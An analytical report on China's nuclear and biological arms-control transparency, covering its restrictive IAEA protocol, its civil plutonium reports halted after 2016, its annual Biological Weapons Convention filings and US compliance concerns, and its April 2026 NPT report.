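| France | Those it designates | 3: fuel factory, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant | Work with countries without nuclear weapons; visits allowed | None |
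| Russia | Those it designates | 1: storage facility | Work with countries without nuclear weapons; no visits | Cases that would endanger its security or national interest |
| United Kingdom | All civil facilities, with security exclusions | 3: enrichment plant, two storage facilities | Work with countries without nuclear weapons; visits allowed | None |
| United States | All civil facilities, with security exclusions | 1: storage facility | Full model; visits allowed | Activities of direct national security significance |

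China ranks in the middle of the group by number of selected facilities, ahead of the United States, but this ranking mostly reflects the IAEA's priorities. The protocols better show what each government was prepared to accept, and China's and Russia's are clearly the most restrictive. India, which is outside the NPT, later agreed to a similar protocol that also doesn't provide for visits, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace.

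The United States adopted the whole model text but added a "national security exclusion", which lets it refuse inspectors access to activities "with direct national security significance" or to information about them. It alone decides when to use the exclusion and does not have to give reasons. The exclusion covers everything under the Department of Defense, including privately owned sites that do important defence work. Where civil and military work share a site, the United States can also let inspectors in but shield part of what is there.

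This is a large loophole, and Uribe and colleagues acknowledge that the United States could in theory use it to block visits entirely, but the United States was the first of the five to host a visit under its protocol. A government that claims such an exclusion has to decide which activities to protect, and its refusals can attract attention. China does not need to invoke an exclusion, because its protocol gives inspectors no right that it might want to refuse. Counting only written exclusions would therefore make China's protocol look more open than the American one, even though inspectors have visited sites under the American protocol and cannot visit any under China's.

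## The civil plutonium reports China stopped filing

The plants in Gansu province that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel are very probably not on the list of facilities China offers to the IAEA. For years, the only official figure for their output came from a short form that China sent to the agency. In the last one, China reported a civil plutonium stock of 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016, and it has not sent another since.

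The form covers this extracted material, called separated plutonium. A state can use it in new fuel or weapons, so other governments want to know how much each state holds and whether that state has a civil use for it.

### What nine states promised to publish

In late 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA that they would follow the same Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium. Their letters and the guidelines are in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), which specialists usually call INFCIRC/549.

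The Guidelines cover how governments guard, store, account for and export civil plutonium. They also ask governments to balance supply and demand, so that no country accumulates far more than its reactors can use. Each government is to publish occasional statements of its nuclear fuel strategy, a yearly figure for its separated plutonium and a yearly estimate of the plutonium still in its used fuel, so that outsiders can judge whether it is keeping that balance.

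China promised less than the other eight countries. In its letter, it agreed to only the first two kinds of publication, so it never committed to reporting on used fuel. Britain, France and the United States also said they intended to place all their civil plutonium under safeguards, while China and Russia said this only about plutonium they moved from military to civil use.

The Guidelines give the IAEA no right to check the figures. Each government fills in its own form, and the agency circulates it to its members. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, adds up the figures each year. According to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*, states declared about 379 tonnes of civil plutonium for the end of 2024, of which only about 146 tonnes were under safeguards by the IAEA or its European counterpart, Euratom.

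### The last form

China sent its last report on 18 September 2017. The covering note, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), describes the figures as part of "China's commitment under the Guidelines".

The form has four main lines, which cover plutonium stored at reprocessing plants, plutonium being made into fuel at factories, plutonium in finished but unused fuel, and plutonium held elsewhere. Three more lines cover plutonium that is foreign-owned, stored abroad or in transit between countries. The government gives the previous year's figure in brackets next to each current one.

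The Guidelines require states to report their figures only to the nearest 100 kilograms, and a state with less than 50 kilograms can say just that. Belgium, for example, reports "not zero, but less than 50 kg". China could have done the same for 2016, but it gave its total to the nearest tenth of a kilogram.

For years, China reported no civil plutonium. It wrote "Non" on every line of its forms for 1999, 2000 and 2001, which appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2002). Its first declared stock was 13.8 kilograms at the end of 2010, according to the entry on China in IPFM's *Countries*. A pilot reprocessing plant had started up in Gansu at about that time.

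The stock then grew by only 27.1 kilograms in six years, or about 4.5 kilograms a year. The pilot plant could separate about 500 kilograms a year, so on China's figures it was working at less than 1 per cent of capacity. That is believable, because *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi 2025) reports that the plant had a series of defects.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state might be able to make a bomb from. The last civil stock China declared, for the end of 2016, was five times that, but this was very little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, used Chinese public sources to reconstruct the history of China's two military plutonium reactors for IPFM's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*. He estimated that China has 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons,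 give or take 0.6 tonnes. The civil stock was about 1.4 per cent of that.

### Late reports and missing ones

Several states have filed late or skipped a year, so one missing report would mean little. The IAEA's online register, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*, lists the date of each filing.

From 2004 to 2008 China filed every March or April. It then sent nothing until December 2010, when it submitted the figures for the ends of 2008 and 2009 together. The 2008 figures were almost two years late, but China had no separated plutonium to report for either year. It later settled into filing between June and September.

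The United States has reported less regularly in recent years. It did not submit its figures for the end of 2017 until August 2019, and the register has no American entry for the end of 2019. It never filed a separate report for the end of 2023, although its next report included some figures for that year.

A report can also seem to be missing because the IAEA has not yet published it. Britain's report for 2023 seemed to be missing in March 2025, but Britain had sent it in September 2024 and the agency did not put it online until June 2025, according to an update to IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023*.

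As of 2 March 2026, China had filed no civil plutonium report for any year from 2017 to 2024. The United States had missed two of those eight years but resumed reporting each time. China had still not resumed by June, when IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) again listed China's 2016 figure as its last. Kobayashi notes that China is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states to have stopped reporting.

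| State | Civil separated plutonium declared for the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 tonnes |
| France | 99.25 tonnes |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes |
| United States | 49.4 tonnes, mostly from its weapons programme |
| Japan | 44.4 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France |
| Belgium | More than zero but less than 50 kilograms |
| Switzerland | Less than 2 kilograms |
| Germany | None in the country |
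| China | No report (40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016) |

The other states' forms have omissions too. Germany does not report the plutonium it owns abroad, which IPFM believes is less than a tonne. An older review by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, found that Belgium left out the foreign plutonium on its territory, although it now reports having none. Each of these omissions affects a single line of the form, whereas China has not reported any of its civil plutonium for eight years.

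### What China has built since 2016

China stopped reporting just as it began building a large-scale plutonium industry. It had started work on a full-sized reprocessing plant in 2015, and most of the other projects began after its last report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China files its last plutonium report; construction of the first fast reactor at Xiapu begins |
| 2018 | Work begins on a plant in Gansu to make plutonium fuel |
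| 2019–2020 | Construction of a second large reprocessing plant and a second fast reactor begins |
| 2023 | The first fast reactor starts trial operation; construction of a third large reprocessing plant begins |
| By mid-2025 | The first large reprocessing plant is running |
| Autumn 2026 | The second fast reactor probably starts trial operation |

The three large reprocessing plants are at Jinta, in Gansu. The first two can each handle 200 tonnes of used fuel a year, four times as much as the pilot plant, and the third probably can too. *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (Zhang 2026) reports that the second plant was complete by the spring of 2026 and was either ready to start soon or already running.

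The reactors at Xiapu are fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. They can also make very pure plutonium-239, which weapons designers prefer to the mixture of isotopes from ordinary power reactors. This is why the US Department of Defense has pointed to the Xiapu reactors as a possible source of material for more warheads.

The first CFR-600 reactor joined the electricity grid in early 2024 and has since passed a week-long test at full power, according to Chinese sources cited by Zhang (2026) in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*. The second has probably been in trial operation since the autumn of 2026. Thermal images from October are consistent with this, but both reactors release their cooling water at the same place, so its warmth cannot show which one is running.

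Over the same period China's nuclear arsenal grew quickly. Kobayashi cites estimates of 350 warheads at the start of 2022 and 600 at the start of 2025. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, gives a figure of about 620 for 2026 and reports that the US Department of Defense expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

### How much plutonium China may have now

Zhang estimated in May 2026 that China had accumulated 4 to 5 tonnes of civil plutonium, about a hundred times the last declared amount. He assumed that the pilot plant, which reached full capacity in 2017 according to one conference report, had produced 500 kilograms a year since then.

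The estimate depends heavily on that one conference report. Kobayashi thinks the plant reached full operation only in about 2019, which would give about 3.5 tonnes by the end of 2025 at the same yearly output. If the plant had continued at its 2010 to 2016 pace, the stock would be about 80 kilograms. That is unlikely, since China probably would not have built much larger plants after such poor results, but the public evidence does not rule out a figure well below Zhang's. The first missing report, for the end of 2017, would have shown whether the stock rose by half a tonne that year.

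The first large plant adds to the uncertainty. It could separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, so it might have produced up to 3 tonnes between mid-2025 and the end of 2026. Given the pilot plant's history, a slow start seems more likely.

The plutonium may have few uses for now. In May, Zhang expected the second reactor at Xiapu to run on Chinese plutonium fuel. It would need about 5.5 tonnes of this fuel a year, containing a tonne of plutonium. In November he reported, citing an industry source, that the reactor is using Russian uranium fuel, as the first one does. If that is right, neither reactor is burning the plutonium from Gansu, and the stock will keep growing. The yearly reports were meant to reveal this kind of imbalance between supply and demand.

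### Why China may have stopped

China stopped reporting its civil plutonium "without giving any specific reasons", in Kobayashi's words. In its April 2026 report to the other NPT members, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs offers only a general defence of limited disclosure. The ministry argues that states should increase nuclear transparency gradually and voluntarily, and warns that "inappropriate transparency" may undermine strategic stability. But that passage is about nuclear weapons policy, and China held much the same views during the almost twenty years it reported its civil plutonium. The parts of the report on safeguards and new reactors cover a small modular reactor and nuclear fusion but do not mention plutonium stocks, reprocessing or Xiapu.

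Bureaucratic neglect could explain one or two missing reports, as it probably did in 2009, but it is a poor explanation for eight. The Guidelines require each government to keep plutonium accounts detailed enough to show the stock at any time, so officials should already have the figure. Other parts of the Chinese government send the OPCW far more complicated declarations every year, ahead of the deadline. Foreign experts have repeatedly pointed out the missing reports, so somebody in Beijing must know about them.

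China might be holding back the reports as a bargaining chip, but that would work best if it told other governments what it wanted in return, and it has made no public demand. It may still see some advantage in keeping its stocks unclear before any talks on a treaty to ban producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. China supports such a treaty, and IPFM believes that China stopped making both materials for weapons by about 1990, but China has never officially declared that it stopped. The same advantage existed throughout the years when China reported its civil stock, so it cannot explain why China stopped reporting when it did.

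The most alarming possibility is that China stopped filing to hide the use of civil plutonium in weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the Japanese institute where Kobayashi works, estimates that China's civil plants could supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if China ignored the political risks. Kobayashi calculates that the 150 warheads China added between 2022 and 2024 required 450 to 600 kilograms of plutonium, yet IPFM's estimate of China's military stock stayed at 2.9 tonnes. He suggests that the estimate may be out of date, that the difference may be within the margin of error, or that China may have added plutonium from civil plants to its military stock.

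IPFM's figure includes the plutonium already inside warheads and subtracts only what China used in nuclear tests or lost in production. Turning stored plutonium into warheads therefore doesn't change the total, so there is no half-tonne shortfall for civil plants to have filled.

China also had no shortage of plutonium for weapons when it stopped reporting. Kobayashi estimates that a warhead contains 3 to 4 kilograms. China had roughly 200 warheads in 2020, about a third of its 2024 arsenal, and they would have contained at most 0.8 tonnes. Even 620 warheads would contain no more than about 2.5 tonnes. A thousand would need 3 to 4 tonnes, which is more than the central estimate of what China has. China may therefore want more plutonium for weapons by about 2030, and planners in 2017 could have foreseen this. But the warheads it has built so far don't require any from civil plants.

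Diverting civil plutonium to weapons would also go against China's promises to foreign suppliers. Zhang notes that China's use of Russian fuel and technology at Xiapu rules out military use of the plutonium the reactors make. The other good potential source is a pair of Canadian-supplied heavy water reactors at Qinshan, which Kobayashi calculates could yield about 350 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. China has told the IAEA that it will use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes. It could break these promises, but it would risk its relations with the countries that supply its nuclear industry.

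A wish to hide a diversion of civil plutonium also doesn't explain well why China stopped reporting. Nobody verifies the reports, so China could have kept sending a plausible figure, which might have avoided the suspicion that its silence attracted. However, satellite images or a defector could later have exposed a false figure and badly embarrassed China, so a cautious official might prefer silence. The missing reports are therefore weak evidence of a secret military programme, though their absence does leave China freer to start one.

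Secrecy about a new and sensitive industry best fits the evidence. China has not officially announced that the first large reprocessing plant or the second fast reactor has started up. Outsiders learned of the third reprocessing plant from satellite images and from tenders for equipment such as a heat exchange station and a liquid waste tank (Zhang 2024). The plutonium reports stopped during this silence, and further reports would have been unusually revealing. As long as China had only one working plant, anyone could have calculated its output, and the length of its breakdowns, by subtracting one year's figure from the next.

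The plant's location in the Jiuquan complex, where China once produced plutonium for weapons, probably made officials even more cautious. In March 2026 the government did take diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a military nuclear facility, but it was one in Chongqing that China had abandoned when it was 85 per cent built.

China could easily have both motives, secrecy and a wish to keep military options open, and outsiders may be unable to separate them, though the next few years should help. If China mainly wants to hide its industry's early troubles, it will have less reason for silence once the plants run well and their plutonium goes into the Xiapu reactors. If it still publishes nothing while its arsenal grows past what its old military stock could supply, the military explanation will become much more likely. At 3.5 kilograms a warhead, the central estimate of that stock is enough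 for about 830 warheads, but the true limit could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,200.

### What China has breached

China broke a voluntary commitment, but not a treaty, when it stopped filing its civil plutonium reports. Neither the NPT nor China's safeguards agreement requires them. In 1997 China told the IAEA that it "intends to publish regular information", and in 2017 it still called this a commitment. The Guidelines set no penalty for a country that stops reporting and no procedure for withdrawing.

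The lapse is a real failure, though not the same kind of violation as hiding a chemical weapons factory. China chose the commitment freely, had already narrowed it to suit itself, and kept to it while it had almost nothing to report. That last detail matters most for a forecast about compute. The other governments that signed the letters have kept publishing, including some with stocks a thousand times larger than China's last figure.

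China could quickly repair much of the damage by resuming the reports. The form also asks for the previous year's figures, so a single report for the end of 2025 would supply the missing ones for 2024. China made up two missing years at once in December 2010. Zhang has urged it to resume reporting, arguing that openness about its plutonium plans is in its own interest.

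## Annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

China has sent no civil plutonium figures since 2017, but every year since 1989 it has sent the United Nations a set of forms on its biological laboratories, disease outbreaks and biodefence work, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to do. Nobody checks the forms. The United States accepts that China files them every year, but says they leave out a weapons programme of more than thirty years and some recent research on marine toxins.

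### What the forms ask

The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has never had inspectors. At a conference in 1986, its members agreed to exchange information on four subjects to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 states worked out the details in spring 1987, and governments sent in the first reports that year, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat in the UN's disarmament office. In 1991 the members added questions on biodefence, past weapons programmes, legislation and vaccine factories. In 2011 they revised the forms again and dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists.

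| Form | What a government reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialise in work directly related to the convention |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence research programmes |
| B | Outbreaks of disease or poisoning by toxins that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research |
| E | Laws and regulations |
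| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes |
| G | Vaccine factories |

A cover sheet lets the government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each subject, so a report can consist of little more than ticks.

Suppose a military medical institute studies a shellfish toxin to find an antidote. This is biodefence, so officials should describe the programme in part 2 of Form A. They send the report by 15 April, and the Implementation Support Unit puts it on a website that all members can read. If the officials leave the programme out, the unit will not find the gap, because the members have never given it a mandate to analyse what the reports contain. It compiles basic statistics, mostly from the ticks on the cover sheets. If another government notices the omission, it could raise the matter with the government that filed the report or complain to the UN Security Council,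 where China has a veto.

Few governments seem to study each other's reports closely. Until 2006 the UN printed them together in one document, typically more than 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages. There is still no budget for translation, although the unit announced in 2023 that its website would offer automatic translation. About 1 per cent of the 437 reports filed from 2017 to 2021 were in Chinese, which is four or five reports. China filed five in those years, so it almost certainly files in Chinese. Many officials who might want to check its reports could not have read them without help.

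According to *BWC confidence building measures*, the reports are only a political commitment, and governments still disagree about whether they must file them or are just encouraged to.

### A long run of filings

The UN's table shows that China filed a report every year from 1989 to 2021, 33 in all. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) confirms that China filed every year up to 2024, and *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the country still does. China joined the convention in 1984 but missed the first two rounds of reports. One Chinese government page dates China's first report to 1988, perhaps because the report filed in 1989 covered the year before. Only 19 states filed in 1989, so China was still an early participant.

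Most members have filed far less regularly. The share filing a report first reached half in 2021, when 92 states did so. The number rose to 104 in 2023 and to more than 110 in 2024, or about six in ten members.

The UN's table marks the years in which a state filed but not the dates, so it shows that China files regularly but not whether it meets the April deadline. By contrast, the OPCW publishes the day each chemical declaration arrives.

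The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* explains that each government decides whether the public may read its report. Only 31 of the 104 reports for 2023 were public. The United States filed two versions that year, one for the public and one for members only. China's foreign ministry lists the subjects of the country's reports on its page about the convention but does not reproduce the reports there.

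The next table sets the number of reports each state filed against what Washington concluded about it in April 2025.

| State | Reports filed, 1987–2021 | US finding, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (before 1992, the Soviet Union) | 35 | Violation: has an offensive programme |
| United States | 35 | Compliant, in its own judgement |
| China | 33 | Concerns |
| India | 15, with none missed since 2009 | No entry |
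| Iran | 11 | Concerns |
| North Korea | 1 | Violation: has an offensive programme |

Regular filing is weak evidence of compliance, as Russia's record shows. Moscow filed a report every year from 1987, but the Soviet government was evidently hiding a biological weapons programme at the same time. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the programme had existed. The U.S. State Department also says that Russia's reports declare "nothing new" on biodefence year after year and have never named any of its defence ministry's biological sites, though this is an accusation by a rival.

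India filed only two annual reports before 2009, and the United States raises no concern about it. A missing report may just mean a government has few staff or little interest in filing.

### What an unchecked report can establish

For *BWC confidence building measures*, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States interviewed 53 experts from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Most of the experts worked on or with national delegations. The paper concludes that the annual reports have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, and attributes this to low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted public access. The study collected opinions and did not compare any country's report with its laboratories, so it does not show how often the reports are wrong.

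If China left a laboratory for the most dangerous germs out of Form A, foreign scientists would have a fair chance of noticing, because such a laboratory is an expensive building with specialised ventilation and its scientists usually publish. This gives China a reason to list it. An answer about a programme that closed forty years ago is harder to check, because the buildings may be gone and the people who worked there may be dead.

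A report also puts a government's claims on record. If satellite images or a defector later contradict them, other governments can point to a specific false claim, which is harder to explain away than silence. They can compare one year's report with the next and ask why a laboratory is no longer listed. But this only works if somebody reads the reports and is willing to raise discrepancies.

These weaknesses may help explain why China has kept filing biological reports but stopped filing plutonium ones. Plutonium reports give a quantity, from which outsiders could work out how well a sensitive plant was running. Biological reports consist mostly of descriptions, which officials can keep general, and a government can also report that nothing has changed. China can therefore file every year without revealing much that it wants to protect.

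### The weapons programme missing from Form F

China's foreign ministry says its reports mainly cover disease outbreaks, laboratories at the highest safety level, legislation, biodefence programmes, publications and vaccine factories, "etc." These topics match every form except Form F, which covers past programmes. The omission is consistent with the American complaint that China has never disclosed an offensive programme, but also with China having ticked "nothing to declare" on that form because it never had such a programme.

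The U.S. State Department believes China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. It writes that "historical information suggests" production at two facilities, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao, Henan province. China reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. Its annual reports have never named either facility.

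The dates matter because China had no duties under the convention until it joined in November 1984. The American report places the production before China signed the convention, which it wrongly dates to 1972, the year the treaty opened for signature. Weapons made at Beijing or Lingbao in the 1960s would therefore not have breached the convention, although China would have had to destroy or convert any that remained when it joined. The report's most serious charge is of weapons work in the late 1980s, which would have been a clear violation, but the published version gives no site or activity for those years.

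The public cannot examine the evidence for the earlier years either. The 2021 edition said that China "had probably weaponized" these agents (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021), but the 2025 edition uses "reportedly". The change may reflect less confidence or just a different editor. The State Department's retreat in 2011 from its earlier accusations about undeclared Chinese chemical facilities is a reason for caution.

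The biological concerns have lasted much longer, appearing in American reports since 1993. Their persistence is weaker evidence than it seems, because China has hardly any way to resolve them. Washington says it has no information showing that China destroyed or converted the programme. China could provide such information only by admitting that the programme existed, and it would have none to provide if the programme never existed.

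China did admit to a past chemical weapons programme in 1997. One explanation for the difference is that chemical declarations are legally binding and inspectors can follow them up, while Form F is a political commitment that nobody checks. Another is that the two admissions would have had different consequences. Making chemical weapons had not breached any treaty China belonged to before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so China could declare the programme without admitting a violation. If China worked on biological weapons after joining the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, as the United States believes, a truthful Form F would admit a violation. This second explanation fits the American account but does not prove it.

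Press accounts have sometimes been imprecise on these points. The Washington Times (2022) wrote that the convention requires China to disclose current and past programmes, although the commitment to report them is politically but not legally binding. In April 2025, the newspaper called the Chinese programme "declared", whereas the State Department complains that China has not declared it.

### Toxin research and the American "concerns"

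The American finding on present-day work is milder than many summaries of it. The U.S. State Department writes that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW [biological weapons] applications", including research on toxins with a possible military use, and that this work "raises concerns regarding its compliance with Article I" of the convention. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The United States "does not have sufficient information to determine whether" China has eliminated its old programme.

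In the same report, the department finds Russia "in violation of its obligations" and concludes that it still has an offensive programme. The department defines a violation as conduct it has determined to be contrary to a treaty, and a concern as a case where it has reason to think a state may not have complied but the facts or the law remain uncertain. By these definitions, the United States has not determined that China is breaking the convention.

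Smaller changes in wording do not support strong conclusions. The 2020 edition referred to "potential" military applications, and the 2021 edition dropped the word, which The Washington Times took as a sign of new intelligence. By 2025 the word had returned. The 2025 edition also says that China "previously" did such work, but a page later says that Chinese military medical institutions did it in 2024.

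The State Department's specific complaint about China's annual reports is that they omit research on marine toxins at Chinese institutions that identify, test and characterise "diverse families of potent toxins". It isn't clear that all such research belongs in the reports. A university department that studies shellfish poisoning needs no high-containment laboratory and may have nothing to do with biodefence, but a military programme to protect soldiers from the same toxin should be declared in part 2 of Form A. Between 2018 and 2020, governments discussed a proposal to clarify that this part covers both military and civilian programmes, so some may have read it more narrowly. The State Department does not say which form China should have used or which institutions it means.

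Chinese toxin research is publicly known because scientists publish it. The Washington Times (2024) cites a March 2014 paper in the *Journal of Applied Biomedicine* in which scientists funded by China's national science foundation identified anatoxins, saxitoxins and tetrodotoxin as potential biological weapons. The paper shows that Chinese-funded scientists knew the toxins were dangerous, but it is weak evidence of a weapons programme, since a government hiding one would have little reason to fund an article about it in an international journal.

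The more serious claim, that the Chinese military conducts or directs such work for purposes that may not be peaceful, rests on intelligence, as does most of what the press has added. The Washington Times wrote in 2021 that more than 40 military institutes "are said to be" engaged in covert biological weapons work, without identifying a source. It suggested that a Chinese military doctor who had defected to Europe might have supplied new information. The State Department's secret annexes may contain much better evidence. Its published report adds only that China is probably able to use public AI tools to help with weapons-related work, which is true of many countries and does not show what China has done.

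In January 2021 the department also alleged that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had carried out secret research for the Chinese military, including animal experiments, since at least 2017. Form A asks for a general description of a high-containment laboratory's work, which would naturally include military research of this kind. The dispute soon became part of the argument about the origin of COVID-19, and the public evidence does not settle whether the military work took place.

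### Denials, counter-charges and cancelled meetings

American and Chinese officials met every year from 2017 to 2019 to discuss these concerns. In 2020 they planned a video meeting because of the pandemic, but the Chinese side did not appear and cited unspecified technical problems. China postponed another virtual meeting in 2021 and cancelled another in early 2022, according to *China's Secretive Work in Biotechnology*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

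A broken connection could explain the first missed meeting, but not the later ones. The talks broke down amid bitter accusations about COVID-19, and Chinese officials may have expected to be interrogated about Wuhan at a meeting on biological research. China gave up a chance to answer privately the questions that its annual reports had left open. The loss may have been small, since the United States had its concerns before the talks began and still had them after three years of meetings. In November 2024, in a speech to the OPCW's annual conference, the United States raised China's interest in toxins and in drugs that could serve as weapons.

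China denies the allegations. In April 2024 Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the State Department's findings false and said the United States was inventing threats as a pretext for containing other countries. He also accused it of endangering the system built on the convention. China's foreign ministry says the country has always carried out all its obligations "in an earnest manner". These replies address American motives and Chinese good faith, but not the questions about Lingbao and the toxin research.

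Chinese officials have in turn suggested that the virus behind COVID-19 came from an American laboratory and that visiting American soldiers brought it to China. The Washington Times reports no evidence for this theory. Beijing has also claimed that the virus arrived on frozen food packaging, which experts considered unlikely. Neither these counter-charges nor the Chinese denials show whether China's own reports are complete.

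Part of the argument over American laboratories is more legitimate. In 2020 the convention's members received a proposal for a new form on military biomedical work that a state carries out on other states' territory. The form would particularly affect the United States, which supports laboratories abroad and says that it is open about them. If the work is as peaceful as it says, filling in another form would be a small burden, though the answers would be no easier to verify than those on the existing forms.

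### The inspections China says it wants

China officially supports a verification system for the convention. In October 2025 Shen Jian, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee that such a system was the most effective way to ensure compliance (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). He is not the Ambassador Shen who represents China at the OPCW. China has also submitted a working paper on verification and wants to reopen negotiations on a binding agreement.

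The earlier negotiations began in the 1990s and produced a draft protocol by 2001. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks then collapsed. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and companies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China took an active part in the talks and regretted their failure.

On this issue China's public position is better than the American one was in 2001, and its acceptance of hundreds of OPCW inspections makes it more believable. But while Washington was blocking inspections, Beijing could call for them with little risk of receiving any. Shen's statement does not specify which sites inspectors could visit. Inspectors limited to declared civil laboratories would learn little about the military medical institutions that worry the United States. At the OPCW, China has supported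 inspections in principle while asking for fewer repeat visits to some of its own plants, and it might well do the same under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The American position may also be shifting. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports in *Biological weapons and health security threats* that in 2025 the United States invited other countries to join a US-led initiative to use AI for monitoring and enforcing the convention. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends creating a body to assess compliance and analyse data, revising the annual reports to fit that body's work, and combining remote surveillance with on-site measures. States could appeal against the body's assessments. Such a body would fill the most obvious gap in the present system, which is that nobody has the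 job of reading the reports that China and other states submit.

A working group of the convention's members has been discussing such ideas since 2023, but progress has been slow. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure, and it adopted its report on the first of three planned days, according to the BWC *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

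The working group made more progress in its August 2026 session. By the end, delegates had agreed on the whole section about the annual reports and almost all of a list of topics for future discussions on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally. The hardest remaining dispute was over limits on trade in biological materials and technology, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes. Some states wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to refuse transfers that might help a weapons programme.

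That left five working days. The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who pointed out that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Even if the delegates succeed, they will have agreed only on recommendations and on what to discuss about verification. A review conference in 2027 would have to consider the recommendations, and any binding system would need further negotiation.

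## China's reports to the NPT compared with those of other nuclear-weapon states

China's reports on how it carries out the Non-Proliferation Treaty are public. The latest, from April 2026, has 97 numbered paragraphs but gives no figures for China's warheads, the missiles and aircraft that carry them, or its stock of plutonium and uranium for weapons. The rules for these reports don't require these figures.

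### Common headings, but no common numbers

The NPT makes states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, but it has no similar way to check whether the five nuclear-weapon states are working towards disarmament, as Article VI requires. Members have tried to fill this gap with written reports. *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (Hartwell, 2026) traces the reports' growing importance to 1995, when many states without nuclear weapons resisted making the treaty permanent unless those five gave assurances about disarming.

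Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and at two of these meetings they made political commitments on reporting. In 2000 they agreed that all of them should send "regular reports" on Article VI. In 2010 they adopted a 64-point action plan in which they called on the five nuclear-weapon states to report on disarmament in 2014, encouraged those five to agree on a standard form, and asked every member to report regularly.

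Japan, Australia and New Zealand wanted the reporting form to cover warheads, missiles and material for weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states instead agreed in 2013 on their own format, drawn up under French leadership. It has common headings for disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but each government decides how much to write under them and whether to give any numbers. China led the work on a companion glossary of 227 nuclear terms, which may prevent misunderstandings but contains no data on any country's weapons.

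China has filed at least one report in each review cycle since then. All five states reported in 2014, according to *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026), and again for the 2022 conference. China filed its latest report in April 2026. This is a better record than most members have, since only 41 states without nuclear weapons filed a report in 2022. But the form has no compulsory contents, so it is easy to file on time, and a report cannot be incomplete in the way that a chemical declaration can.

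### What China reported in April 2026

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the report on 21 April, six days before the conference opened. Its section on disarmament is mostly about doctrine. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances, and is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states to do so. It also promises unconditionally not to use or threaten to use them against states without them. The Central Military Commission keeps the weapons at a "moderate level of alert" in normal times and would raise it if another country made a nuclear threat.

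The report's most specific passage about hardware names five missiles that China showed at its parade in September 2025. The JingLei-1 is launched from the air, the JuLang-3 from submarines, and the DongFeng-61, the DongFeng-5C and a new version of the DongFeng-31 from land. The report doesn't include how many of each missile China has or how many warheads they carry, so foreign governments could learn as much from watching the parade.

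China cites the closure of nuclear weapons facilities in Chongqing and Qinghai as evidence of restraint, along with the diplomats' visit to the unfinished Chongqing site in March 2026. The diplomats would have learned more from visiting a working site, even with much of it covered up.

China's report gives specific figures on subjects other than its arsenal. It states that the country irradiates 1.73 million tonnes of food and farm products a year, that it gave the IAEA equipment worth 490,000 euros, and that one of its fusion experiments ran for 1,066 seconds. The closest it comes to a figure for the size of the arsenal is its statement that China's force is "nowhere near" that of the United States or Russia. It does not mention the roughly 300 new missile silos that, according to NTI's *China*, came to light in 2021 and 2022.

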